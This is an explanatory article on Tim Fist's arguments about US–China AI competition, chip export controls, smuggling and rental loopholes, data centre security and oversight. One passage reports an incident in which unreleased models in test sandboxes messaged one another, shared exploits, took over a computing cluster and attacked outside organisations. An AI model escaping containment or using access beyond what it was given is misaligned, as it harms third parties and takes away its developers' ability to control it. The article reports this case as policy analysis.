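# Tim Fist on US–China AI competition and AI safety

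## Tim Fist and his argument in outline

Tim Fist is an engineer turned policy analyst who directs emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington nonprofit that researches innovation policy. He studies who has the computing power behind artificial intelligence, or compute, where companies install it, and what a government can do with an advantage in it. In testimony and reports since 2024, most of them with co-authors, he has argued that the United States should keep its lead over China in compute, build the next generation of AI data centres at home, guard them against theft, and use the time its lead gives it to make AI safer.

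Fist came to policy from industry. He spent four years as a machine learning engineer, according to his profile at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where he is a research affiliate. Part of that career was at Eliiza, a machine learning consultancy, and he then ran strategy at Fathom Radiant, a company developing AI hardware. By 2023 he was a fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank on defence and foreign policy, and his Institute for Progress (IFP) biography still lists him as an adjunct there. According to ITIF, another Washington think tank, he is also a doctoral candidate in engineering at Oxford, working on the security of AI chips. He was IFP's director of emerging technology policy when he testified to Congress in April 2025, and IFP's team page still listed him in that post in August 2026.

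### Chips, electricity and export controls

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. One chip would take far too long, so developers link thousands of specialised chips into a training cluster, where they exchange results at regular intervals. Fist and Arnab Datta examined the consequences in *How to Build the Future of AI in the United States*, an October 2024 paper for the Institute for Progress. By their figures, the compute used to train the largest models had grown about fivefold a year for fifteen years.

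A developer can get more compute from a faster cluster, fuller use of the cluster it has, or a longer training run. GPT-4 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, on a cluster only about six times as fast. The rest of the increase came from a run that lasted 95 days instead of 15 and software that kept the chips busier (33% of their peak speed, up from 20%). Fist and Datta calculated that perfect use of the chips would gain a further factor of 2.5. Longer runs would gain about 4.4, since beyond roughly 14 months a developer does better to start later with improved hardware and software. Together these give a factor of 11, enough for eighteen months of fivefold annual growth before the cluster itself has to grow.

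Chip shortages slow data centres everywhere, but Fist and Datta considered power the obstacle specific to the United States, and they worried that it would push American companies to build in places such as the Gulf states. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 25,000 chips drawing about 30 megawatts, as much as 25,000 American households. Fist and Datta expected the largest clusters of 2030 to hold around a million chips and draw five gigawatts, the output of several nuclear power plants. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) cite a newer projection from the Electric Power Research Institute that a single training run in 2030 will draw between 4 and 14 gigawatts.

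Export controls are US government rules, administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, that limit sales of sensitive technology abroad. The two kinds relevant here cover AI chips and the machines that make them. The chip restrictions focused on China when they were introduced in 2022, and a 2023 update extended them to 43 more countries. The restrictions on chipmaking machines make it harder for Chinese manufacturers to produce substitutes. According to Fist and colleagues, both kinds had gaps in August 2026. Washington had approved sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, Chinese companies could legally rent still better chips through cloud services, and no China-wide ban covered deep-ultraviolet immersion equipment, which prints circuits onto silicon. Fist and his co-authors favour controls on compute because they think policy can durably restrict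 it, unlike the other main inputs to AI, algorithms and training data.

### Safety, security and governability

AI safety, security and governability are recurring aims in Fist's work, and they are easy to confuse because one data centre can serve all three. AI safety means preventing serious harm from AI, whether people misuse a system or the system acts against its developer's intentions. In an August 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion, Fist and Khan gave an example of each: AI that helps someone engineer a virus faster than others can build defences, and models whose developers lose control of them. Security here means protecting models, chips and data centres against theft and sabotage, above all by states. Governability is a government's ability to see how large amounts of compute are used and to set conditions it can enforce.

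An incident in July 2026 shows how the three differ. OpenAI was testing unreleased models in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them off the internet. Copies of the models found a way to message one another, shared software exploits, took over an OpenAI computing cluster and attacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that provides AI infrastructure. This was a failure of safety, but nobody had stolen the model. Fist and colleagues point out that the weights were still on OpenAI's servers, so the company could deactivate the model and restrict access to it once it noticed. Governability also fell short, because neither California's SB-53 nor New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier AI, would have required OpenAI to disclose what had happened.

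The case is a slightly imperfect illustration. It does not show that OpenAI guarded its weights well, and Fist and his co-authors believe that AI companies cannot currently stop a well-resourced state from stealing them. A sandbox failure is also a security problem in the ordinary sense. But a model whose weights no foreign service could steal might still do damage through the access its own developer gave it. Conversely, a thief could copy a well-behaved model and retrain it for attacks.

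The remedies overlap more than the aims do. Fist and colleagues want the government to prototype a highly secure cluster, mainly to keep foreign states out. They add that developers could test dangerous models there with less risk that the models escape.

### The argument as six premises

In the October 2024 paper, Fist and Datta gave three reasons for keeping the most advanced training clusters in the United States. The economic reason was that whoever has the biggest clusters will capture much of the value of AI. The second reason, which they called governance, was that Washington would have less oversight of the most powerful models, and of who obtains their dangerous capabilities, if companies trained those models elsewhere. The security reason was that American intelligence agencies are better placed to defend data centres on American soil. Fist and Datta made the same three points in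 February 2025 in *Compute in America: A Policy Playbook*, also for the Institute for Progress, although its executive summary names only the economic and security advantages.

So the grouping is Fist and Datta's own, but the sequence of premises below is a reconstruction based on texts from 2024 to 2026. The congressional testimony is the only one of these that Fist wrote alone.

1. Compute largely decides who builds frontier models. The source is the Institute for Progress' *Compute in America* (2024), the overview of the series to which Fist and Datta contributed. It starts from what AI researchers call the "bitter lesson": methods that learn from massive computation beat methods into which people have written their own knowledge. Between GPT-1 in 2018 and the best language models of 2024 the basic architecture hardly changed, while training compute grew a millionfold. The obvious worry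 is that algorithms improve as well. Fist and Datta estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, and replied that better algorithms make every chip more productive, so more chips still mean a better model. That answers the worry about who reaches a new capability first. It does much less to settle who reaches it eventually, since a laggard can arrive later with fewer chips, or train its model on the outputs of an American one.

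2. The United States and its allies control most of the supply. Fist, Tao Burga and Tim Hwang state this in *Preparing for Launch*, an essay of August 2025 for the Institute for Progress. Fist had drawn the practical conclusion four months earlier, in testimony to the House science committee: Chinese developers' dependence on American technology, Fist (2025) told the committee, gives Washington leverage, and he cited the Chinese company DeepSeek, which relied on Nvidia chips. The words "and its allies" carry a lot of weight. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the vast majority of AI chips, and some of the machines that Washington wants to keep out of China come from allied countries. The power to withhold is therefore partly borrowed.

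3. The order in which AI capabilities arrive affects the outcome, and no other strong democracy could take over the lead. These are really two claims, both from *Preparing for Launch*. The first is that AI is path-dependent, meaning that early choices constrain later ones. Fist, Burga and Hwang give three grounds for it. Today's models are general-purpose, so a wide range of good and bad applications is open. Many offensive capabilities have a defensive twin: AI that could design a deadly virus could also improve the monitoring of pathogens, and AI that breaks into computer systems could find and repair the same flaws, so it matters which version comes first. And progress is fastest where training data are plentiful and real-world obstacles few, which means that someone who supplies the missing data or removes the obstacle can change the order.

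The second claim is that the United States should be the one to steer AI. The three authors see only a handful of notable AI companies outside the United States and China. They write that the European Union can regulate foreign firms, but only the two big powers can build the technology on which everyone else will depend. They offer Chinese mass surveillance as an example of where Chinese leadership could lead, and write, "There is no realistic plan B." They have decent evidence that the United States has the capacity to lead, including private investment in AI more than ten times that of any other country. Their argument also requires that the United States would steer better, and for this they cite the nuclear non-proliferation policy, the Human Genome Project, and Operation Warp Speed, which helped deliver a COVID vaccine in nine months. These precedents show that an American government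 can redirect a technology when it decides to, but not that one will do so with AI. Path dependence also means that a leader that chooses badly fixes the path for others.

4. Export controls preserve the lead only for a time. In his testimony Fist called the controls "the main — and perhaps only — obstacle" to Chinese parity in AI capabilities. With Burga and Hwang he wrote that they "can't maintain our advantage forever". The two statements are compatible, and together they make the position rather tense: the strongest tool is also a perishable one. The 2026 report supplies a mechanism. Fist and colleagues think that the efficiency of training compute may be rising at least tenfold a year, on a broader measure than the threefold estimate of 2024. At such a rate, a capability that takes a giant cluster today will before long need only a modest one, and new high-risk capabilities will spread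 whatever Washington does about chips.

5. The lead is therefore worth little unless the United States uses it to steer AI. Fist, Burga and Hwang say that controls will have been "a poor use of policy effort" otherwise. The step from the fourth premise to this one depends on the third. If the order of arrival made no difference, a few years' lead would still bring profits and some military advantage, but there would be nothing to steer. What "using" the lead involves has changed between the texts. In 2025 it meant public investment in research that markets neglect, defensive technologies especially. In 2026 Fist and colleagues added two further uses: American companies with a longer lead could move compute from automating AI research to work on alignment and security, and the government would have more leverage in negotiations over shared risks. Both are things a leader could do. A company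 that faces close American rivals may feel no freer to slow down because its Chinese rivals are further behind.

6. Models built in the United States must be protected and open to oversight. The case for protection is the stronger half. Training a frontier model takes enormous capital and energy, while running a stolen copy takes comparatively little, so one successful theft could cancel the lead on which the fourth and fifth premises depend. In the February 2025 playbook Fist and Datta explain why companies will not solve this alone: each is racing the others, and one that pays for defences against state hackers risks falling behind. Their remedy is an exchange in which the government speeds up energy and permits, and companies commit to security.

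Fist and Datta argue more briefly about oversight, mostly on the grounds that Washington can better supervise what happens on its own territory. Location does help, since a data centre in Texas is under US jurisdiction, but someone still has to write the rule that says what its operator must report. OpenAI is an American company, and the state laws would still have allowed it not to disclose the July 2026 incident. Washington has also tried to set conditions on American chips wherever they are. Fist and Datta themselves mention a Commerce Department rule, which the Trump administration later abandoned, that capped the number of chips many data centres abroad could receive.

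## The American lead in computing power

In December 2024 and January 2025 DeepSeek released V3 and R1, two models that anyone could download and that came close to the best American ones. Some commentators called this a "Sputnik moment", a comparison Fist called misleading in his April 2025 testimony. Sputnik was a leap ahead built with Soviet technology, while DeepSeek used Nvidia chips and an architecture that Google researchers had invented. Fist estimated that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the American frontier.

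The eight-month figure comes from a single comparison. V3 performed about as well on benchmarks as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that the American developer Anthropic had reportedly finished training eight months earlier. DeepSeek put V3's computing costs at $5.6 million, about a tenth of what Fist estimated equivalent American models had cost. He thought this was fairly close to the industry trend, in which the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about fourfold a year. His own figures suggest a larger departure from the trend, because at that rate costs would fall by a factor of only about 2.5 in eight months, rather than ten.

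In the testimony, Fist based his claim that export controls are the main and perhaps only obstacle to Chinese parity on an earlier paper from his own institute. He also quoted DeepSeek's founder, who had said that the company lacked high-end chips rather than money. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, October 2025), which Fist wrote with Adamson, Khan and Burga, makes a fuller case. They argue that China produces more science and engineering doctorates than the United States, has several times its electricity-generating capacity, and can train on the same public internet data, which leaves chips as the remaining obstacle.

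### The B30A calculation

Nvidia's flagship chip in late 2025 was the B300, from its Blackwell generation. According to press reports, the company planned a smaller version for China, the B30A, with half the performance at about half the price. A Chinese developer could match a B300 cluster's computing power by linking twice as many B30As. Fist and his co-authors calculated that this would cost 1.1 times as much for servers, twice as much for networking and 0.8 times as much for energy. Weighted by each item's share of a typical cluster's cost (71%, 19% and 10%), the total is 1.24 times as much. They round this to a 20% premium, which a state subsidy could easily cover.

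They then estimated how many chips each country would acquire in 2026, measured in B300-equivalents, which weight each AI chip by its performance relative to a B300. American chip designers would produce 6.89 million. If none went to China, US buyers would get 75% of them, about 5.17 million, and buyers in partner countries would get the rest. China would make 167,000, based on the average of two forecasts for Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, plus 50% for its domestic rivals. The US would then have a 31-to-1 advantage over China.

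If smugglers divert 4% of planned American output, China gains about 276,000 B300-equivalents, more than it makes itself. Its total rises to 443,000 and the ratio drops to 11.7, assuming that manufacturers make extra chips to replace the smuggled ones (elastic supply). If supply is inelastic, each smuggled chip leaves one fewer for other buyers, and the ratio drops to 11.2.

The other scenarios concern legal sales. In the conservative one, China buys 26% of the chips Nvidia had planned to make, which matches China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. In the baseline, China stockpiles chips and buys 45%. In the aggressive one, other American chip companies also sell to China. The quantities below are calculated from those percentages.

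| Scenario for 2026 | American chips reaching China (B300-equivalents) | US advantage, elastic supply | US advantage, inelastic supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 0 | 31 | 31 |
| No exports, 4% smuggled | 276,000 | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| Conservative B30A sales | 1.13 million | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Baseline B30A sales | 1.95 million | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Aggressive sales by all US firms | 3.10 million | 1.6 | China ahead, 1.1 to 1 |

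(For the elastic version of the last row, the text of the report has China buying 31% of planned output. The ratio of 1.6 only comes out if it buys 45%, and 31% is then China's share of the industry's revenue.)

The ratio of 31 depends heavily on the estimate of Chinese production. The two Huawei forecasts were 62,000 and 160,000. Using the lower one instead of the average raises the ratio to about 56, and using the higher one lowers it to about 22. By the same report's estimate, China will produce enough high-bandwidth memory, which every leading AI chip needs, for only 55,000 B300-equivalents in 2026. So the 167,000 presumably includes chips that use stockpiled Korean memory.

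More importantly, these ratios cover only one year's new chips. Fist and his co-authors put the American lead in installed chips, meaning all those already running, at about fivefold in October 2025. A year of purchases at 31 to 1 would raise that lead, while a year at 2.4 to 1 would lower it. The ratios also count chips that American cloud companies rent to Chinese customers as American.

### The same sum for Hopper chips

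The Trump administration decided in November 2025 not to export Blackwell chips, and the debate turned to the H200, the best chip in Nvidia's previous generation, Hopper. In December, the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) repeated the earlier analysis. It estimates that the United States would have an advantage in new chips of between 21 to 1 and 49 to 1 if there were no exports and no smuggling.

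The range arises because AI chips can calculate with eight-bit numbers or, less accurately, with four-bit numbers. A B300 does three times as many operations per second with four-bit numbers as with eight-bit numbers, while Hopper and Huawei chips have no four-bit mode. The advantage is 21-fold if American companies stay with eight bits and 49-fold if they switch entirely to four. The earlier figure of 31 lies in between because it used the measure in US export rules, which only partly counts four-bit speed.

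Unlimited H200 sales would cut the advantage to between 1.3 and 4.0 for eight-bit processing, or between 2.1 and 6.7 if American companies make full use of four-bit processing. (The report's summary gives the lowest figure as 1.2.) That is slightly better for the United States than B30A sales, mainly because a training cluster of H200s costs about 50% more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s. The H200 would still have been the best chip legally on sale in China. It has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's Ascend 910C, and Huawei does not plan to match it before the last quarter of 2027.

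### Smuggled and rented chips

The 4% in the smuggling scenario derives from Grunewald and Fist's (2025) working paper for CNAS, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, which used open-source evidence and a probabilistic model to estimate how many chips were smuggled in 2024. The estimates ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000, according to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025).

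The Blackwell report took the median, assumed that all the chips were H100s (a Hopper chip with the H200's processing power) and converted them into 37,000 B300-equivalents, or 4% of that year's American output. It then assumed that smuggling would grow at the same rate as production. The same method gives an American advantage in 2026 of about 28 if the true number for 2024 was 10,000, and about 7 if it was 300,000.

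Later evidence makes the low end hard to believe. The research group Epoch AI added up allegations of diverted or missing chips that totalled almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, a quarter of what China is thought to have imported legally or made itself. Few of these allegations have been proven in court, and Epoch's figure for the resale market is not fully independent because it draws partly on an earlier estimate by Grunewald and Fist. Using customs data, which are independent of that estimate, Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Tavenner (2026) cites an estimate in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled in those two years.

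Chinese companies can also rent chips they are not allowed to buy. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, describes Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company that spent at least $4.6 billion on Nvidia servers to rent to Chinese firms, including Alibaba. He thinks smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. If he is right, perfect enforcement would nearly halve the compute available to Chinese developers.

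### US policy up to December 2026

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 to China for a 25% fee, according to a legal commentary on JD Supra. In January the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials had previously presumed they would refuse licences for such chips. They would now judge applications case by case if the chip's "total processing performance" was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth was also below a set limit. Exporters had to certify that American customers would face no delays, and shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of those to US customers. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, said in its press release that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

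Blackwell chips remained above the threshold in the January rule. The Institute for Progress estimated the B30A at about 30,000 on the same scale, so an application to sell it would still face a presumption of denial.

Very little then happened for months. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up approvals. But in July 2026 Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had reached China, Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. The first deliveries came in August under Chinese import licences. Each buyer had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

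In November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth there in a single quarter. It gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. That is nearly 160,000 B300-equivalents by the Institute for Progress' conversion rate, about as much computing power as the institute expected China to manufacture in all of 2026.

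While Beijing was turning away chips, Washington moved to restrict the renting of computing power to Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Anyone supplying advanced American chips to a data centre anywhere now needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to obtain one. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. It also requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, unless the chips are going to American companies there.

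"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or only about 760 H200s or 200 B300s, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Linked data centres count as one, which makes it harder to stay under the limit by splitting a customer's work between sites. In principle, this closes the cloud loophole that Fist and his colleagues complained about in August, but officials will review applications case by case, so the rule's effect depends heavily on how many they grant. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, Rhodium Group says the policy could turn either to deal-making with Beijing or to strict enforcement, but considers a middle path more likely.

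### Objections to the controls

Fist and his co-authors dispute the claim, made by supporters of chip sales, that controls speed up Chinese chipmaking by handing Huawei a captive market. They argue that Huawei is short of factory capacity, not customers. In 2025 the United States and its partners could make 35 to 38 times as many advanced processors as China, adjusted for quality. An estimated 5% to 20% of Huawei's AI chips came out usable, against a likely 60% to 80% for Blackwell, and accounting for this widens the gap to 170 to 180 times. An H200 sold to China would therefore add to Huawei's output instead of replacing it. They also argue that Beijing can reserve a market for Huawei whatever Washington sells.

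This is persuasive as an account of 2025 and 2026 but less so over a decade, because the objection is about investment. The Institute for Progress itself cites a forecast that SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer, would raise its output of Huawei processors 2.75-fold in 2026, and says that Chinese chipmakers are expanding because they recognise how vulnerable they are. The controls are surely a large part of the reason they recognise it. But selling chips to China now would not necessarily change their view, since Beijing mostly declined the chance to import a better chip than any Chinese company makes.

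That refusal also counts against one of the institute's forecasts. Fist and his co-authors expected Chinese import restrictions to end soon or shrink because domestic factories could not meet demand. They were probably right about the factories, but Beijing restricted imports anyway. Their export scenarios assume that Chinese companies can import whatever they are willing to pay for, which was not the case in 2026.

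Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, considers chipmaking equipment a better target than chips. Fist and his co-authors also put equipment first for the long term. They want to ban all sales of deep-ultraviolet immersion machines to China, where most buyers could still get some of them. They cite an analyst who doubts that Chinese firms will win a meaningful share of the market for these machines within ten years. Their reply about factories depends entirely on the equipment controls. Chip controls matter in the meantime because a ban on machines does not stop a company from importing finished chips.

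Another objection, from the Brookings Institution, is that the case for chip controls depends on superintelligence being near. This objection has some force. Some of the benefits that the Institute for Progress lists, such as more cloud business and more AI companies, do not require superintelligence, but they are ordinary commercial gains and have to be weighed against Nvidia's lost sales. The case becomes much stronger if AI is about to speed up its own development, because a lead of a year or two could then grow before China's factories catch up. Rhodium considers this possibility, known as recursive self-improvement, central to the current debate.

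The bluntest criticism of the controls is that they have already failed, or cannot work alone. The smuggling figures partly support this. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. But controls can still be effective despite smuggling. In the Blackwell report's smuggling scenario, the United States acquires over eleven times as much new compute as China, compared with four times or less if B30A chips are sold legally. Fist agrees that controls cannot work alone. He told Congress that they are not a way to avoid competing, and spent most of his testimony on research, energy and talent.

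The large American lead in chips has so far produced a modest lead in models. In December 2026 the best openly downloadable models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the strongest American ones, much as Fist said of DeepSeek in 2025. A rough calculation helps explain why the gap is so small. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, as Fist and Datta assumed in 2024, a country with a fifth of its rival's compute can reach that capability about 18 months after the rival. If it falls tenfold a year, which Fist and his colleagues now think possible, the delay is a little over eight months, and even a 31-fold advantage in compute would give a lead of only about a year and a half.

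## Security and oversight as conditions for building fast

Fist and Datta wanted companies to get faster access to energy and permits in exchange for better security, to protect the American lead in models from foreign spies. In their February 2025 playbook for IFP, they proposed that the federal government set up "Special Compute Zones", where companies could quickly build training clusters of at least five gigawatts, about 50 times the size of the largest then running. The government would also help finance the power plants, and the companies would need defences that could withstand the best state-backed hackers. The zones could go wherever power is quickest to build, such as federal land, retiring coal sites or areas with good geothermal prospects, because training doesn't require fast responses to nearby users.

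Fist and Datta listed five things the president could do without Congress:

1. Appoint a "czar" to coordinate the agencies.
2. Review federal land and energy assets for suitable sites.
3. Use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president intervene in industry for national defence, to lend money and to move data centres' orders for turbines and transformers to the front of the queue.
4. Exempt harmless early steps, such as design work, from environmental review, so that federal loans can pay for them sooner.
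5. Launch a programme to secure AI data centres.

The security programme starts from existing standards, including the strictest tier of the Pentagon's certification for contractors. Fist and Datta thought these standards were a useful baseline but incomplete for AI, so they also wanted the FBI and the intelligence services to screen staff, track chip shipments and stage attacks on data centres to find their weak points.

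In a March submission to the White House, with Fist as lead author, IFP (2025) said that no AI training data centre had reached level 4 on a security scale from the research organisation RAND. A data centre at that level can withstand routine attacks by the most capable states. IFP thought the industry could get there within a few years, and asked the Pentagon to build a pilot.

### Why companies skimp on security

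Fist said on the Lawfare podcast *Tim Fist and Arnab Datta on the Race to Build AI Infrastructure* (Frazier, Fist and colleagues, 2025) that companies care about security, but that none would accept falling six months behind to be the most secure in America.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, illustrated here with invented payoffs. Two rival companies each decide whether to pay for strong security. If both pay, each gets 3. If neither pays, each gets 2. If only one pays, it falls behind and gets 1, while its rival gets 4.

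| | Both pay for security | Only one pays | Neither pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 3 each | 1 for the payer, 4 for the other | 2 each |
| Aid worth 2, only for companies that pay | 5 each | 3 for the payer, 4 for the other | 2 each |
| Aid worth 2 for everyone | 5 each | 3 for the payer, 6 for the other | 4 each |

Without aid, a company does better by skipping security whatever its rival does. Its payoff is 4 instead of 3 if the rival pays for security, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival doesn't. Both companies therefore skip it and get 2, although each would get 3 if both paid for it. If only companies that pay for security get the aid, paying becomes the better choice in both cases (5 instead of 4, or 3 instead of 2). If both companies get the aid regardless, all the payoffs rise by 2 and skipping is still better.

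In this example, skipping is always worth 1 more than paying, so the conditional aid has to be worth more than 1. It also has to be something a company can't get elsewhere. Fist and Datta put electricity at only about 5% of the cost of owning an AI data centre, so cheaper power would hardly affect a company's decision. The main thing the government can offer is time, which matters because the chips last about four years and rivals are building too. But companies can also save time by going to Gulf states, or by staying in the US if Washington grants fast permits without conditions.

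The table leaves out the public, which would bear much of the harm from a stolen model. Even companies that escaped the dilemma might therefore buy too little security. Besides lacking money, private companies don't have the expertise to defend against the most sophisticated attackers, according to Fist and Datta, who therefore want the intelligence agencies involved.

In ChinaTalk's *Energy*, an interview with Fist, Datta and a former Biden official, Fist said the models will probably get stolen eventually, despite the defences. But he expected developers to use their best models internally first, when there are fewer ways to attack them. Keeping a model safe during that period would let its developer use it for AI research and cyber-defence. Fist admitted there was "some hand-waving" in this.

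The host, Jordan Schneider, worried that if China fell far enough behind, it might prefer sabotaging American data centres to stealing from them. Fist agreed that defence against sabotage had to be a huge part of the investment, and mentioned research on cheap drone strikes. Schneider also thought that FBI checks on every AI researcher would leave the United States without an AI industry, because the labs need Chinese nationals. This concern seems fair, since the playbook's screening would cover everyone with access to sensitive information or hardware, which at a frontier developer could be much of the research staff.

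### What happened to the conditions

President Biden had already signed a version of the bargain on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. Under his order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), the Defense and Energy departments would each look for at least three sites to lease to builders of frontier data centres. The leases had to include security standards that expressly covered model weights. Tenants had to disclose their investors and sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, on evaluating the models they developed or ran at the site. They also had to buy enough new clean power to match the data centre's consumption hour by hour.

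Fist and Datta criticized the order for lacking a good plan for environmental reviews or turbine shortages, ruling out ordinary gas power, and setting security requirements they considered too weak. They asked President Trump for a new order that would deal with all three problems.

In July 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order. His replacement, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), offers financial support, federal land and quicker reviews to data centres that add more than 100 megawatts of demand. It does much of what Fist and Datta wanted on permits and gas, but it is weaker on security than Biden's order, with no standard for protecting model weights and no provision for testing models. It mentions national security only in general terms, for instance as one of several ways for a project to qualify for help. In its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates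 Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the White House criticised the old order's diversity and climate requirements, but revoking the order also removed its security and testing terms.

The administration's AI Action Plan, also from July 2025, did recommend new technical standards for high-security AI data centres, according to the Security Industry Association's *What the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan Means for the Security Industry* (2025). But those centres are meant for the military and intelligence agencies, as Jones Day explains in *White House Releases Plan to Build US AI Infrastructure* (2025). The plan also doesn't bind agencies or companies, as Latham & Watkins points out in *President Trump AI Action Plan Key Insights*.

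That left the federal sites, where the government, as landlord, can put conditions in the lease. Fist had told Congress in April 2025 that the Energy Department's leasing plans would create what he and Datta called Special Compute Zones, and he asked the department to write security requirements to protect against nation-state attackers. In July the department chose four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina.

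A year later NNSA (2026), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, picked Amentum to negotiate a lease at Savannah River for a one-gigawatt data centre. The site would also have about two gigawatts of generation, from gas at first and nuclear later. At Paducah, the investment firm Brookfield will develop a $100 billion complex with its own gas plant and batteries, according to the Associated Press report *Kentucky uranium enrichment site is being transformed into AI campus* (2026), and the department had announced a similar project in Ohio in March. The department is not accepting the proposals it had invited for Oak Ridge, Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* in August.

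NNSA's announcement mentions "safety and security evaluations" before any final lease, but no standard for protecting models. Unless the negotiators add one, the government will have allowed fast building without a binding security condition, the case in the last row of the table. Fist and Datta had deliberately relied on executive action, which a later president can revoke. Biden's security terms were especially vulnerable to being revoked because they were in the same document as climate rules that his successor was sure to reject.

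### Gas power and environmental review

Fist and Datta defend building gas plants, despite their carbon dioxide emissions, mainly because they are faster to build than the cleaner alternatives. They estimated that a gas plant takes at least three years to build, next-generation geothermal four and small nuclear reactors six. They also argue that if companies can't use gas, the likely alternative is coal, which is dirtier. Utilities were due to retire 74 coal plants by the end of 2029, but could keep them open to power data centres.

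They acknowledge the drawbacks. The largest turbine maker had reportedly sold out beyond 2030. A gas plant takes about 20 years to pay for itself, and Fist told ChinaTalk that gas would probably be obsolete in about ten. The comparison with coal is convincing where a coal plant would otherwise stay open, but weaker where a company could instead build solar panels and batteries, which Fist said were already better than gas in many areas. Giving data centres priority for turbines would also make other buyers wait longer, because it doesn't increase the supply of turbines in the short run.

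Environmental review is the other contentious issue. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the effects of major decisions before making them, and opponents of a project can sue if an agency does this badly. Datta told ChinaTalk that he and Fist wanted to streamline the procedure and limit lawsuits, rather than escape environmental rules. Their exemptions for early loans fit that description, since they would leave laws such as the Clean Water Act in force.

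But other parts of the playbook go further. Fist and Datta suggest a national security exemption from the Endangered Species Act, which would let projects proceed regardless of the harm to wildlife, and using secrecy rules to keep details from potential opponents, which would make it harder for them to sue. They also think a clause in the Defense Production Act might let agencies waive NEPA requirements altogether for high-priority data centres, though they acknowledge that projects under that act have always had NEPA reviews. Datta's reply doesn't really cover these proposals.

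Ben Della Rocca, who led the work on Biden's order in the White House, said in the same interview that legal shortcuts attract lawsuits if they aren't airtight. A court can halt a project before construction starts, so an aggressive exemption may end up delaying the project. Trump's order instead presumes that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not amount to substantial federal control, so such aid needs no NEPA review.

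Local opposition has also become an obstacle. Officials are turning to federal land partly to overcome it, according to SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026).

### Oversight through location

The playbook says that building at home "ensures that the US can meaningfully oversee" the development of powerful models. In rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, a shorter version of the proposal that he wrote alone, Fist makes the more modest claim that the United States would have the option of withholding the models' capabilities from its adversaries.

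There is a good case against putting the most sensitive clusters abroad. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that foreign governments may be able to compel companies to disclose data or alter their operations. A host country could also use the data centres as leverage in a dispute. The data centres may be hard to defend, too. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East. Brookings wants to work out which kinds of computing can go where, and on what conditions, and does not conclude that everything should stay in America.

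Those risks come from building abroad, but oversight at home still needs a legal rule, as the OpenAI incident showed. Biden's leases for federal sites would have included one that gave the AI Safety Institute a way to access the models there, but the government now offers the same land without that term.

### Chips that report on themselves

In earlier work, Fist described a kind of oversight that depends much less on location. In *Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 report for CNAS, Onni Aarne, Fist and Caleb Withers proposed building mechanisms into AI chips to enforce rules.

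Checking a chip's location relies on a secret key stored inside the chip, which it uses to sign messages. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number and returns it. The delay limits how far away the chip can be. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres from the server. For a chip sold to a company in Singapore, that would rule out mainland China.

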